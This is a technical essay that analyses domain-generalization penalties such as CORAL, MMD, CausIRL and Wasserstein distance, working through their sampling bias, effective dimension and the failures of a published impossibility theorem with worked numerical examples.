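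Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Adversarial Networks*, proposed a method now known as CDANN, which takes the label into account. Its adversary has to tell photographed giraffes from sketched giraffes, so it no longer helps the adversary if giraffes are more common in one domain than in another. They aim to make the joint distribution of features and labels the same in every domain, and say their method can do this as long as the classes in the target domain are not severely unbalanced. Comparing domains one class at a time also leaves less data for each comparison. In a batch of 32 images from PACS, which has seven classes, each class has fewer than five examples per domain on average.

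In the PACS results that Chevalley and colleagues report, neither conditioning on the label nor comparing whole distributions improved accuracy. With models selected by accuracy on the training domains, average accuracy on the unseen domain was 86.2% for CORAL, 85.5% for ERM, 84.6% for MMD, 83.6% for DANN and 82.6% for CDANN. This ranking gives no sign that CORAL lost accuracy by ignoring higher moments, but it doesn't prove that they are useless, because the methods also differ in how easy they are to optimise.

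### Wasserstein distance

Wasserstein distance measures how far one would have to move the examples of one domain to turn its distribution into the other's. It is the smallest possible average distance moved:

W(P, Q) = min E ‖x − y‖

The minimum is over all ways of pairing draws x from P with draws y from Q. For {0, 1} and {2, 3}, each example moves by 2, so W = 2. For {0, 2} and {1, 3}, W = 1. If one domain is always 0 and the other always θ, then W = |θ|, which falls steadily as the domains approach each other. A penalty based on W therefore gives a useful gradient even when a perfect domain classifier gives none. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* describes a method that uses this distance to align training domains.

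Like MMD, W equals the largest difference between a function's averages in the two domains. For W, the function can be any whose output never changes by more than its input does.

### The characteristic-function loss

*CFL* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2025) proposes comparing domains by their characteristic functions. For a vector of frequencies w, a domain's characteristic function is the average of exp(i w·x) over its examples x, where i is the square root of −1. This means averaging the cosine and the sine of w·x. Together, the values at all frequencies determine the distribution. The penalty is the squared difference between two domains' characteristic functions, averaged over a set of frequencies, and it is added to the classification loss with λ = 0.1.

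They present this as a way around the difficulty of estimating probability densities in high dimensions, but MMD also avoids estimating densities. The two penalties are closely related. If the frequencies come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/σ, the average squared size of the difference is exactly MMD² with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth σ. A finite set of frequencies approximates this average.

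Such comparisons can still work in high dimensions. Gretton and colleagues compared gene-activity measurements from normal and tumour tissue, using samples of 25 with 12,600 dimensions. Two of their MMD tests detected the difference in about 99% of runs, but their two more conservative tests never did.

Almansour and Tonguz trained a ResNet-50 on PACS with cartoons as the source and sketches as the target. The distance between these two domains fell from 0.107 to 0.024. The distances involving photographs and art paintings, which they did not use in training, also fell. The distance between photographs and paintings dropped from 0.044 to 0.002.

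This is weak evidence that the method helps a model generalise. The paper measures the distances with the same formula that training minimised, and it reports no classification accuracy. Shrinking all the features towards zero would also reduce all these distances, including those between domains the network had never seen.

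## Matching random mixtures of domains with CausIRL

CausIRL uses the same distances as CORAL and MMD but applies them to random mixtures of the training domains instead of the domains themselves. Chevalley and colleagues derive it from a causal model of how the data arise. Nguyen and colleagues criticise it along with CORAL.

### The causal model

In the CausIRL model, the label Y and the domain D both influence a set of hidden factors, and these factors generate the input X. For a picture of a giraffe, the length of the neck might depend only on the label, the thickness of the lines only on the domain, and the colour of the coat on both. A network computes its features from X, so D can affect the features only through the factors.

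A representation is invariant, in their sense, if D has no total causal effect on it. The word "total" covers every path from D to the features. To test for an effect, one would assign D at random, ignoring everything else about the example, and check whether the features still depend on it. (The definition printed in the paper swaps the two variables, but the intervention has to be on the cause.)

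A feature can be correlated with the domain D in the data even if D has no causal effect on it. Suppose again that 80% of photographs and 20% of sketches show giraffes. A feature that measures neck length is then correlated with the domain. But showing the same animal in another style would not change the length of its neck, so D has no causal effect on the feature.

### Changing the mix as an intervention

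A dataset like PACS does not show the same animal in every style, so researchers can't run this test directly, but they can change how many examples come from each domain. One pool might contain 70% photographs and 30% sketches, and another the reverse. If D has no effect on the features, the argument goes, their distribution should be the same in both pools.

Chevalley and colleagues call this a soft intervention on D, meaning that D is drawn from a chosen distribution independently of the other variables. *Information Theoretic Measures of Causal Influences during Transient Neural Events* (2022) uses the term the same way. A hard intervention would fix D at a single value, such as "photograph". In *Generative Intervention Models for Causal Perturbation Modeling* (2024), by contrast, a soft intervention changes a variable's distribution but leaves the causal graph intact, and a hard one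 cuts the variable off from its causes. By that definition, drawing D independently is a hard intervention if D has causes.

Remixing the domains is equivalent to intervening on D only if the label and the domain have no common cause. Remixing changes how often each domain occurs, but each domain keeps its own labels. In the example, giraffes make up 62% of the pool with mostly photographs and 38% of the pool with mostly sketches, whereas a real intervention on D would have left the share of giraffes unchanged. The distribution of the neck-length feature therefore differs between the pools, so a matching penalty discourages the feature even though it is invariant by the causal definition.

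### The algorithm

One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw b labelled examples from each of the m domains and run them through the network.
2. Choose a random split point for each domain and cut its batch in two there.
3. Pool the first pieces of all the batches, and separately pool the second pieces.
4. Compute one distance between the two pools, using either CORAL or MMD, and use it as the penalty.

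Take three domains with 32 examples each, and suppose the split points are 8, 20 and 30. The pools then contain 58 and 38 examples:

| | Examples in pool 1 | Weight in pool 1 | Examples in pool 2 | Weight in pool 2 | Difference in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 8 | 0.138 | 24 | 0.632 | −0.494 |
| Paintings | 20 | 0.345 | 12 | 0.316 | +0.029 |
| Cartoons | 30 | 0.517 | 2 | 0.053 | +0.465 |

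With m domains, pairwise matching computes m(m − 1)/2 distances, which is 3 for three domains and 45 for ten. CausIRL always computes one, because each pool can contain examples from every domain. In the code, a single comparison replaces the loop over pairs. The pools are larger than the original batches, so computing time may not fall by the same factor.

A single comparison can miss differences between domains. If all three split points were 8, each pool would contain the domains in equal proportions, and the penalty would measure only sampling error, no matter how different the domains were. But the split points change at every step, and the distance is zero for every possible split only if the domains are identical. With unlimited data, perfect matching therefore means the same thing for CausIRL as for the pairwise methods.

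### Why the penalty is softer

Two mixtures of the same ingredients are usually more alike than the ingredients are. For MMD, it is possible to say exactly how much more. Let w_e be the difference in weight for domain e, as in the last column of the table. Apart from sampling error,

MMD²(pool 1, pool 2) = −Σ w_e w_f MMD²(e, f)

where the sum runs over all pairs of domains. This follows because a mixture's mean embedding is the weighted average of its domains' embeddings, and the differences in weight sum to zero. In the example, the formula gives

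0.014 · MMD²(photographs, paintings) + 0.229 · MMD²(photographs, cartoons) − 0.013 · MMD²(paintings, cartoons)

If all three pairs are equally far apart, the penalty is 23% of what pairwise matching would give. Nearly all of it comes from the pair of photographs and cartoons. The coefficient for paintings and cartoons is negative, so at this step the penalty falls slightly if they move apart.

These peculiarities average out over many steps. Because the batches are all the same size, every pair of domains has, by symmetry, the same positive average coefficient. If every split point is equally likely, the expected penalty for three domains is about 18% of the average pairwise MMD². On average, CausIRL with MMD is therefore pairwise MMD with λ divided by about 5.6, plus random variation in which domains each step compares. The fraction shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m for m domains, and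 would be about 0.7% for 100 domains. A fair comparison between the two methods requires tuning λ separately for each.

The relation is less simple with CORAL, because mixing domains turns differences in their means into differences in variance between the pools. Suppose a feature has variance 1 in every domain, with mean 0 in photographs and paintings and mean 2 in cartoons. Its variance is about 2.0 in pool 1 and 1.2 in pool 2. The covariance term is therefore positive even though every domain has the same variance, and it falls to zero once the means match.

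Softening also makes the bias in MMD estimates larger relative to the real difference between domains. For pools of n₁ and n₂ examples, the factor 2/b in the bias formula becomes 1/n₁ + 1/n₂. With pools of 58 and 38, the bias falls to about 70% of its value for two batches of 32, while the real difference between equally distant domains falls to 23%. A larger share of the penalty therefore rewards the network for making all its features alike, whatever domain they come from.

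Chevalley and colleagues report that CausIRL improves on existing methods in domain generalisation, but it does not always help. *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (2023) compared how well algorithms tell dividing cells from lookalikes. Accuracy was 75.3 ± 1.8% with pairwise MMD and 69.3 ± 4.3% with the CausIRL version of MMD, while the pairwise and CausIRL versions of CORAL were within 0.3 points of each other.

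### The synthetic experiment

In Chevalley and colleagues' synthetic experiment, a penalty with λ = 10 hid the domain completely but left label accuracy at only 54.2%, which they blame on a correlation between Y and D. Such a correlation can certainly be costly. In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019), a theorem about two groups and a binary label gives the minimum cost. If predictions have the same distribution in both groups, then

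error in group 0 + error in group 1 ≥ |p₀ − p₁|

where p₀ and p₁ are the proportions of positive labels in the two groups. The proof is short. If a classifier gives positive predictions at the same rate r in both groups, its error rates are at least |p₀ − r| and |p₁ − r|, and these add up to at least |p₀ − p₁|.

But Y and D are independent in the synthetic data, so the proportions are equal and the theorem sets no minimum error. Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, go further and say that when the two variables are independent, a network can reach both goals at once, predicting one and hiding the other.

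Matching can reduce accuracy even when the label Y and the domain D are uncorrelated, if the input mixes their effects in a way that no function can undo. Suppose Y and D are independent fair coin flips, coded 0 or 1, and the input is their sum. The best classifier is right 75% of the time, because inputs of 0 and 2 reveal the label and an input of 1 does not. The input is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in domain 0, and equally likely to be 1 or 2 in domain 1. The feature distributions can match only if the network maps 0 and 2 to the same features, and it then loses all information about the label.

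In Chevalley and colleagues' experiment, a function can undo the mixing. The input G1 depends only on the label, and the inputs G2 and G3 depend on the domain. Subtracting twice G3 from G2 cancels the effect of the domain and leaves a noisy signal of the label. If a network outputs G1 and G2 − 2·G3, its output contains no information about the domain, and a classifier using both values can predict the label with about 75% accuracy, compared with 69% for G1 alone.

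Bias in the MMD estimate may be why training missed this solution. With two pools of 48 examples and a single Gaussian kernel, the bias can be as large as 0.042, or 0.42 after multiplying by λ = 10. Using the two invariant signals instead of guessing would reduce the classification loss by only about 0.19, so a network could lower its total loss by making its features nearly constant. High dimensionality was not the cause, because the network had only three inputs.

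### The Adult experiment

Chevalley and colleagues also applied their method to fairness, using the Adult dataset from the 1994 US census. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from features that do not reveal their gender, so gender takes the place of the domain. Both genders appear in training and testing, so the experiment does not test generalisation to a new domain.

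They reused code and baseline results from Roy and Boddeti, who report 85% accuracy with the original data. Roy and Boddeti's method trains the features so that a second network's predictions of gender are as uncertain as possible. It reached 84.6% accuracy on income, and a new classifier trained on the finished features predicted gender with 65.5% accuracy.

These numbers leave little room to distinguish good methods from bad ones. Zhao and Gordon report that 67.3% of the people in the dataset are men, and that 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women have high incomes. Always answering "low income" is therefore right about 75% of the time, and always answering "man" is right 67.3% of the time. Features with no information would score only about ten points below the original data on income.

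Here the label really is correlated with the variable to hide, so some trade-off is unavoidable. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) contains a result that shows how sharp it can be. Suppose features have the same distribution for men and women overall, and also among people with the same income label. Write f₁ for the features' distribution among high earners and f₀ for low earners. Matching overall then requires

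0.310 f₁ + 0.690 f₀ = 0.113 f₁ + 0.887 f₀

which holds only if f₁ = f₀, so the features say nothing about income. A feature driven by the label alone has the same distribution for men and women with equal incomes. On data like these, it can therefore match across mixtures of the two groups only if it is useless.

Imperfect matching avoids this extreme. Zhao and Gordon trained an adversarial network on the Adult dataset and varied the weight on the adversary's loss. Without an adversary, the error rate was 15.7%, and the proportions of men and women with a positive prediction differed by 18.9 percentage points. At a weight of 5, the gap fell to 3.2 points and the error rate rose to 16.6%. Raising the weight to 50 narrowed the gap only slightly, to 2.8 points, but increased the error rate to 20.1%. As in the synthetic experiment, a very heavy penalty destroyed useful information.

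Chevalley and colleagues say that they changed the number of features so that training could optimise the MMD penalty. On Adult they used two, whereas Roy and Boddeti's networks have 64 units in each hidden layer. Two features are enough for Adult because a single number can hold the predicted probability of a high income, but a task with seven categories generally needs more.

The remark suggests that the number of features affects how well MMD works in training, but gives no reason. Sampling error could be the reason, and so could the kernel's bandwidth. If the d features are independent with variance 1, the average squared distance between two examples is 2d, which is 4 for two features and 128 for 64. A Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 gives a similarity of 0.135 at a squared distance of 4 and practically zero at 128. Increasing σ in proportion to √d would prevent this drop in similarity without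 removing any features.

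## What a small batch reveals about many features

Nguyen and colleagues' first criticism is that statistics estimated from sparse, high-dimensional features are unreliable. CORAL in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's experiments is a good test case, with 2,048 features and 32 examples per domain. The criticism is right about the penalty as people usually compute it, but a different formula removes the largest error without dropping any features.

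### At most 31 directions

The covariance matrix of a batch of b examples is the sum of b matrices, divided by b − 1. Each of these d × d matrices is one example's deviation from the batch mean multiplied by its own transpose, so it has variance only in the direction of that deviation. The deviations sum to zero, so in a batch of 32, any 31 of them determine the last one. The deviations therefore span at most 31 dimensions, and the covariance matrix has rank at most 31.

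The batch has no variance in the other 2,017 directions. Suppose the features are independent with variance 1, so the true variance is 1 in every direction. The total variance in the batch is still about 2,048, but all of it lies in 31 directions, with an average of about 66 in each.

*Shrinkage MMSE estimators of covariances beyond the zero-mean and stationary variance assumptions* (2024) warns that such a matrix is bad for any method that has to invert it, as linear CORAL does. The CORAL penalty only subtracts one covariance matrix from another, so it still works when both have low rank.

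A batch can measure every feature even though its covariance matrix has low rank. In any direction chosen before the batch is drawn, such as a single feature, the 32 examples generally have 32 different values. Their variance estimates the true variance with a typical error of √(2/31), or about 25%, regardless of d. The 2,017 directions in which the examples don't vary differ from batch to batch, so one can find them only after seeing the batch.

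### The expected gap between two batches

If two features are independent, their true covariance is 0, but a batch of 32 typically gives an estimate that is off by about 0.18. The squared difference between two domains' estimates then averages 2/31, or about 0.065. One such error would not matter, but CORAL adds up the squared differences over more than four million matrix entries, and squared errors cannot cancel.

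The exact size of this effect follows from a short calculation. Write Σ_e for the true covariance matrix in domain e and S_e for the estimate from a batch. Then

S_e − S_f = (Σ_e − Σ_f) + (S_e − Σ_e) − (S_f − Σ_f)

The last two brackets are sampling errors. Each averages zero, and they are independent of each other, so the cross terms vanish on squaring and averaging:

E‖S_e − S_f‖² = ‖Σ_e − Σ_f‖² + E‖S_e − Σ_e‖² + E‖S_f − Σ_f‖²

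For each domain, E‖S − Σ‖² equals E tr(S²) − tr(Σ²). Here tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, so tr Σ is the total variance and tr(Σ²) is the sum of all the squared entries of Σ. Chen, Wiesel and colleagues (2009), in *Shrinkage Algorithms for MMSE Covariance Estimation*, give the missing average for n normally distributed examples with a known mean:

E tr(S²) = (1 + 1/n) tr(Σ²) + (tr Σ)²/n

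Estimating the mean from the same batch uses up one example, so n becomes b − 1. The expected squared gap between two batches is therefore the true gap plus, for each domain,

(tr(Σ²) + (tr Σ)²) / (b − 1)

With d independent features of variance 1, tr(Σ²) = d and (tr Σ)² = d², so the sampling offset from the two domains together is 2d(d + 1)/(b − 1) for batches of size b. This is about 15.6 in Sun and Saenko's setting, which has 31 class scores and batches of 128, and about 270,700 with 2,048 features and batches of 32.

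Suppose a tenth of the features have variance 2 in one domain and 1 in the other. The true gap is then about 3 for 31 features and 205 for 2,048. The offset is about 5 times the true gap with 31 features and 1,300 times with 2,048.

The offset also changes with the features. Doubling those variances in one domain raises the expected penalty for 2,048 features from 270,700 to 299,400, but only 205 of this increase comes from the difference between the domains, and the rest comes from the larger total variance. Doubling the same variances in the other domain too makes the domains match perfectly again, yet the penalty rises further, to 327,600. With 31 features and batches of 128, the penalty correctly rises from 15.6 to 20.4 when the domains differ and falls to 18.9 when they match again.

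These figures assume normally distributed features. The features of a ResNet-50 are not normal, and heavier tails would make the offset larger.

### Offset and fluctuation

A constant offset would be harmless, because adding 270,700 to the loss at every step does not change the gradient. But training can be harmed by variation in the penalty from batch to batch, and by changes in the offset as the network changes its features.

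For identical domains with 2,048 independent features and b = 32, the penalty has a standard deviation of about 2,165. This is less than 1% of the offset but more than ten times the true gap of 205. Most of this variation comes from differences in the lengths of the feature vectors, and a better formula removes it.

The formula comes from statistics, where researchers often have thousands of measurements per sample but few samples. Li and Chen wanted to test whether sets of genes vary together in the same way under two conditions (*Two sample tests for high-dimensional covariance matrices*, 2012). They point out that tr(S²) is a poor estimate of tr(Σ²) in high dimensions. If the features have mean zero, tr(S²) is essentially an average of (x·x′)² over all pairs of examples in the batch, including each example paired with itself. With 2,048 independent features, a self-pair contributes about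 4.2 million, while a pair of different examples contributes about 2,048.

Li and Chen's estimate leaves out the self-pairs and adds terms that correct for the unknown mean. Its average is exactly the true gap, so it has no offset. If both domains have covariance Σ, its standard deviation is approximately

2(1/b + 1/b) tr(Σ²) = 4d/b

where the last step assumes independent features with variance 1. For 2,048 features and b = 32, this gives 256, so the true gap of 205 is smaller than the noise in a single pair of batches. They derive this as a limit for large b and d, which makes it approximate at b = 32.

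The two settings differ in batch size as well as number of features, so the number of features alone may not explain this. The table separates their effects. The last column gives the power of Li and Chen's test, meaning its chance of detecting a real difference, calculated from their formula at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| d | b | True gap | Offset for identical domains | Standard deviation without offset | Chance of detecting the gap |
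|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 32 | 3.1 | 64 | 3.9 | 19% |
| 31 | 128 | 3.1 | 15.6 | 0.97 | 81% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 205 | 270,700 | 256 | 17% |
| 2,048 | 128 | 205 | 66,100 | 64 | 88% |

The number of features, d, strongly affects the offset but hardly affects the chance of detecting a difference. If a fixed share of the features changes, the true gap and the standard deviation of Li and Chen's estimate both grow in proportion to d. With 32 examples, the difference is hard to detect because the batch is so small.

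More features can even make a difference easier to detect, because a small shift in every feature adds up faster than the sampling noise does. In DomainBed, CORAL compares means as well as covariances. Suppose that every feature's mean differs by 0.1 between two domains and that b = 32. With 31 features, the squared distance between the true means is 0.31, and sampling noise in the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.49. With 2,048 features, the squared distance is 20.5 and the standard deviation is 4.

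High dimension does make a difference between domains harder to detect when only a few features differ. If only three variances double, the true gap is 3 whether d is 31 or 2,048, and noise of 256 hides it. Correlations between features also change these numbers, because the number of directions in which the features really vary matters more than d.

### What averaging over batches leaves

One reply to this criticism is that training does not depend on any single batch. The network takes many small steps, each with a new batch, and random errors in the gradients largely cancel. With Li and Chen's estimate, for example, averaging over 100 batches would reduce the noise from 256 to about 26, well below the true gap of 205.

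The reply is correct about random fluctuation. But averaging a gradient over many batches gives the gradient of the expected penalty, which includes the offset. The offset doesn't depend on how well the domains match. It gets smaller only when the variance of the features does, so it adds a steady pressure to shrink the features.

To see how strong this pressure is, suppose again that the features are independent, and that one of them has variance v_e in domain e and v_f in domain f. Increasing v_e slightly changes the two parts of the expected penalty at these rates:

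- true gap: 2(v_e − v_f)
- offset: 2(v_e + tr Σ_e)/(b − 1)

For a feature with variance 2 in one domain and 1 in the other, the true gap pushes the larger variance down and the smaller one up, each at a rate of 2. With 31 features and batches of 128, the offset pushes both down, but only at rates of about 0.6 and 0.5, so the larger variance still falls and the smaller one rises, as intended. With 2,048 features and batches of 32, the offset pushes both down at rates of about 145 and 132. Both variances then fall, and the difference between the domains has almost no influence on the direction of training.

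In this example, the penalty raises the smaller variance only if b is greater than d + 2, which would take more than 2,050 examples per domain. The number of features does cause a problem here, and averaging over batches of 32 will not fix it, however many batches are used.

The same pressure appears in the gradient for a single example, which multiplies the example's deviation from the mean by S_e − S_f. Even if the domains are identical, the variance along an example's direction appears to be about 67 in its own batch, mainly because the batch includes that example. In the other domain's batch, the variance along the same direction is about 1. Because of this apparent difference, the penalty pulls every example in both domains towards its own domain's mean.

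How much harm this does is less clear. In DomainBed, the covariance term is divided by d² and the mean term by d. For identical domains with unit variances, the terms come to about 0.065 and 0.063. At the default weight of 1, a network could lower its loss by at most about 0.13 by making all its features constant. On PACS, with seven equally common classes, its classification loss would then be at least ln 7, or 1.95, so the offset is too small to make this worthwhile. Milder shrinkage may reduce accuracy only slightly, since the final classifier can compensate. The more likely harm is that the penalty achieves little. After the same division, the true gap in the example is about 0.00005, so a network that reduces the penalty does so almost entirely by shrinking its features.

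Raising λ cannot help, because it multiplies the offset and the true gap equally. Li and Chen's estimate removes the offset while keeping all 2,048 features. They also suggest a version that requires less computation, which subtracts the batch mean first and then averages only over pairs of different examples, but they note that it is biased. With 2,048 features and 32 examples, it leaves an offset of about 8,200, or 40 times the true gap, because subtracting the batch mean makes different examples negatively correlated. The full formula is therefore the better choice for correcting CORAL at this batch size.

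Another common remedy for noisy covariance matrices is shrinkage in a different sense, which pulls the estimate towards a simpler matrix. Chen and colleagues mix S with a multiple of the identity matrix that has the same total variance:

(1 − ρ)S + ρ(tr S/d)I

They derive the value of ρ that minimises the expected error for normally distributed data. When the true covariance is a multiple of the identity, the best ρ is 1, so the estimate discards everything in S except its total variance. Shrinkage is a good way to estimate one covariance matrix, but it doesn't solve the matching problem. With ρ = 1 for both domains, CORAL's covariance term would compare only their total variances. A smaller ρ would weaken the real differences between S_e and S_f along with the noise.

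The size of the training set also limits how accurately the gap can be estimated, because averaging over more batches adds no information beyond the images in the set. PACS has about 2,500 images per domain, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz train on 80% of them, or about 2,000. With 2,048 independent features of variance 1, the squared gap between the covariance matrices of two complete training sets would average about 4,200 even if the domains were identical. This is far less than 270,700 but still 20 times the true gap of 205. Applying Li and Chen's estimate to small batches does not remove this error, because the estimate would average out to the gap between the two training sets, not the gap between the domains they were drawn from.

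### How fast the distances converge

Domains can also be compared by their whole distributions rather than just their covariances, using distances such as Wasserstein distance and MMD. The sampling error of these distances is usually described by how fast it falls as b grows, and the two look very different by this measure.

Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, study the Wasserstein distance between a distribution and a sample of b examples from it. For a distribution with a density on a bounded region in d > 2 dimensions, the distance falls in proportion to b^(−1/d). Halving the distance therefore takes 2^d times as many examples. This factor is about two billion for d = 31 and has 617 digits for d = 2,048. Choosing the examples cleverly would not improve the rate, because the lower bound applies to any set of b points.

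Suppose each example has 2,048 independent normal features with variance 1. Two random examples are almost always between 60 and 68 apart, whichever domains they come from. The Wasserstein distance between two batches of 32 is therefore in the low sixties even if the domains are identical. Shifting every feature's mean by 0.1 in one domain makes the true distance between the domains 4.5, but the distance between the batches grows by only about 0.2.

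Weed and Bach show that the rate b^(−1/d) is often too pessimistic, because the actual rate depends on a distribution's intrinsic dimension, which can be much lower than the number of coordinates. If the features lie on a five-dimensional surface, halving the error takes about 32 times as many examples whether the surface sits in 31 dimensions or 2,048. The error can also fall much faster at small sample sizes than at large ones. Suppose a network's features form seven tight clusters, one for each class. Even a modest batch gives a fair estimate of the share of examples in each cluster, so the error falls quickly at first and slows only when it is about as small as the clusters' width.

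MMD converges at a rate that doesn't depend on dimension. With a Gaussian kernel, a domain's mean embedding is the average of one length-1 vector per example. The expected squared error of an average of b independent vectors is their variance divided by b. Vectors of length 1 have variance at most 1, so the typical error is at most 1/√b, however many features the network has. For b = 32, this bound is about 0.18.

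The 1/√b rate means that the error doesn't grow with dimension, but this doesn't fully answer the charge of sparsity, because a comparison between domains also needs a difference large enough to stand out from the error. In CORAL, for example, the sampling offset after division by d² is close to 2/(b − 1) for any large d, so by this standard its error doesn't depend on dimension either. Yet in the example where a tenth of the variances double, the true gap after the same division is 0.1/d, which becomes tiny as d grows. MMD can lose its signal in a similar way if the kernel's bandwidth doesn't suit the number of features.

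### An impossibility theorem

Dong and colleagues go further than Nguyen and colleagues and offer a theorem. It has two parts:

- If d > b + 1, then for any batch there are infinitely many domains that assign the batch the same probability.
- If d > 2b + 1, then for any two batches there are infinitely many domains, each of which makes the two batches equally probable.

Both conditions hold for 2,048 features and 32 examples. Dong and colleagues conclude that aligning whole distributions is "basically impossible given such few data points", and that this makes methods such as CORAL and MMD generally ineffective.

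The conclusion does not follow, because the same thing happens when data are plentiful. A normal distribution over two features with means of zero has three adjustable numbers, its two variances and its covariance. Fixing the probability it gives to a batch of any size imposes only one equation, which leaves two of those numbers free.

Infinitely many domains can fit a batch equally well even when the batch has enough examples to identify a better one. Suppose a batch has a million examples with two features, where the average square of each feature is 1 and the average product of the two is 0. A normal distribution with variance 2 in one direction and variance ½ in the perpendicular direction assigns the batch the same probability density whichever way the first direction points, so infinitely many domains are tied. But a million examples are clearly enough to learn about two features, and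 the batch is e^250,000 times more probable under the standard normal distribution than under any of the tied ones.

The second part of the theorem has a similar weakness. If any distribution can count as a domain, that part holds even for a single feature, without the condition d > 2b + 1, because infinitely many smooth densities have the same height at all 2b points.

The proof considers only normal distributions with mean zero, and under that restriction the second part is false in every dimension. Doubling every feature of every example in a batch that is not all zeros gives a batch that is less probable under every such distribution, because the density always falls as one moves directly away from zero. The proof goes wrong where it solves linear equations for the eigenvalues of a matrix. It shows that the equations have nonzero solutions, but does not check that the eigenvalues are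 all positive, as a normal distribution requires.

One step in the proof of the first part does depend on having more features than examples. A batch of b examples spans at most b directions. Rotating the distribution within the remaining directions doesn't change the probability of the batch, so the batch provides no evidence about which rotated version it came from. With 32 examples and 2,048 features, at least 2,016 directions lie outside the batch's span.

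This limits what one batch can reveal, but it is weaker than the theorem's conclusion for two reasons. First, the unobserved directions change with every batch, so a lasting difference between domains cannot go unobserved throughout training. If each batch adds 31 new directions, 67 batches are enough to cover all 2,048. Second, a matching penalty requires only a usable estimate of how far apart two domains are, which is a single number, rather than each domain's full distribution. Li and Chen can estimate such a number when d is much larger than b, and their theory sets no fixed limit on the ratio of d to b.

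Dong and colleagues' own method gives some indirect evidence that sampling error falls gradually as the amount of data increases. It keeps a moving average over recent batches, which by their calculation raises the equivalent batch size from 32 to 640. They note that the theorem still applies at 640, since its second condition holds for 2,048 features until b reaches 1,024, but they report that the moving average improves performance. If matching were impossible below that threshold, moving from 32 to 640 should make no difference.

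## Redundant and irrelevant dimensions

Second, Nguyen and colleagues argue that many dimensions are irrelevant or redundant, and that the noise they add obscures how far apart the domains are. Redundant features repeat what other features contain, which does little harm to a matching penalty. But irrelevant features, which vary independently and in the same way in every domain, can hide a real difference between the domains in other features.

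### Redundant features and effective dimension

Suppose one network has 32 independent features, and a wider network outputs each of them 64 times, for a total of 2,048. Every entry of the covariance matrix now appears 64² times, so the squared gap between two batches' covariances is 4,096 times larger. CORAL in DomainBed divides this gap by d², which grows by the same factor, so the penalty is the same as with 32 features for any two batches. The term for the means doesn't change either. With MMD, every squared distance becomes 64 times larger, and a bandwidth set to the median distance grows to match.

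Redundancy matters when some features are copied more than others. If one feature has 100 copies and another has only one, the same change in variance counts 10,000 times as much in CORAL's penalty for the first. The penalty then depends mostly on whichever features the network happens to repeat most, and more data would not correct this.

Real features are rarely exact copies, but many of them are correlated. Effective dimension takes this into account:

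d_eff = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²)

For 2,048 independent features with equal variances, d_eff is 2,048. For the 32 features with 64 copies each, it is 32. Two features with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 count as about 1.1. Substituting d_eff into the formula for CORAL's sampling offset gives, for two domains with the same covariance matrix,

offset = 2(1 + d_eff) · tr(Σ²) / (b − 1)

Here tr(Σ²) is the squared Frobenius norm of the covariance matrix. With 32 examples per domain, the offset is 132 times tr(Σ²) if d_eff is 2,048, but only 3.3 times tr(Σ²) if d_eff is 50.

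Measured values are much closer to 50. *Geometric Stability* (2026) reports effective dimension, which it calls participation ratio, for 170 models. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, the mean was 51.64, and the highest of 36 model families reached 98.98. The same family reached 227.85 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. *When Are Predictions Enough?* (2026) combined the features of six image networks into one vector of 9,984 numbers and found an effective dimension of 47.5. Wider networks do not necessarily have a higher effective dimension. In *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a related measure fell sharply during training and fell further in larger networks.

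A single training batch is too small for this measurement. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that small samples make the effective dimension look too low. When all the features are known and only the examples are a sample, their approximation becomes

1/measured ≈ 1/b + 1/true

With 32 examples, a true value of 2,048 would appear as about 31.5 and a true value of 50 as about 19.5. They also derive a corrected estimate that leaves out terms using the same example twice, much as Li and Chen's estimate does for the covariance gap.

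An effective dimension of 50 greatly reduces CORAL's problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the variance is spread evenly over 50 directions and doubles in a tenth of them in one domain. The offset is then about 33 times the true gap, compared with 1,320 times for 2,048 independent features. The penalty is meant to raise the smaller variance in these directions, but it does so only if a batch has more than 52 examples per domain, compared with more than 2,050 for the independent features. DomainBed's default of 32 is too few, but 64 would be enough. Directions with less variance need more examples, about 500 for one with a tenth of the average variance.

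### Irrelevant features and MMD

Irrelevant features are a problem when the domains differ in only a few places. CORAL has this weakness: doubling three variances among 2,048 features produces a gap far smaller than the sampling noise. MMD has it too, and in one case there is an exact formula. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, derive MMD² for two normal distributions that differ only in their means. If all the features are independent with variance 1, and μ is the difference between the means, a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth σ gives

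MMD² = 2(1 + 2/σ²)^(−d/2) · [1 − exp(−‖μ‖² / (2(σ² + 2)))]

The factor (1 + 2/σ²)^(−d/2) is the average similarity between two examples from the same domain. The bracketed term depends on the size of the shift relative to the bandwidth.

Suppose the mean of one feature differs by 1 between the domains, and the other d − 1 features are irrelevant. The table compares a fixed bandwidth with one that grows with d, which is close to the best choice here. The sampling error is the standard deviation of the unbiased estimate when the domains are identical, with σ² = d and 32 examples from each domain.

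| d | MMD² with σ² = d | Sampling error | MMD² with σ² = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.020 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.0072 | 0.0046 | 0.000000007 |
| 256 | 0.0014 | 0.0020 | 7 × 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| 2,048 | 0.00018 | 0.00072 | 10⁻³⁰⁹ |

With a fixed bandwidth, MMD² halves with every two features added and quickly approaches zero. If the bandwidth instead grows with dimension (σ² = d), MMD² falls roughly in proportion to 1/d. The sampling error falls more slowly, so a difference that is six times the error at d = 2 is a quarter of the error at d = 2,048.

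A larger λ could make up for the smaller MMD², and averaging over many batches would reduce the random error. Neither would reduce the bias in the estimate that Chevalley and colleagues' code uses. That bias is about a quarter of the true MMD² at d = 2 and about 220 times the true value at d = 2,048.

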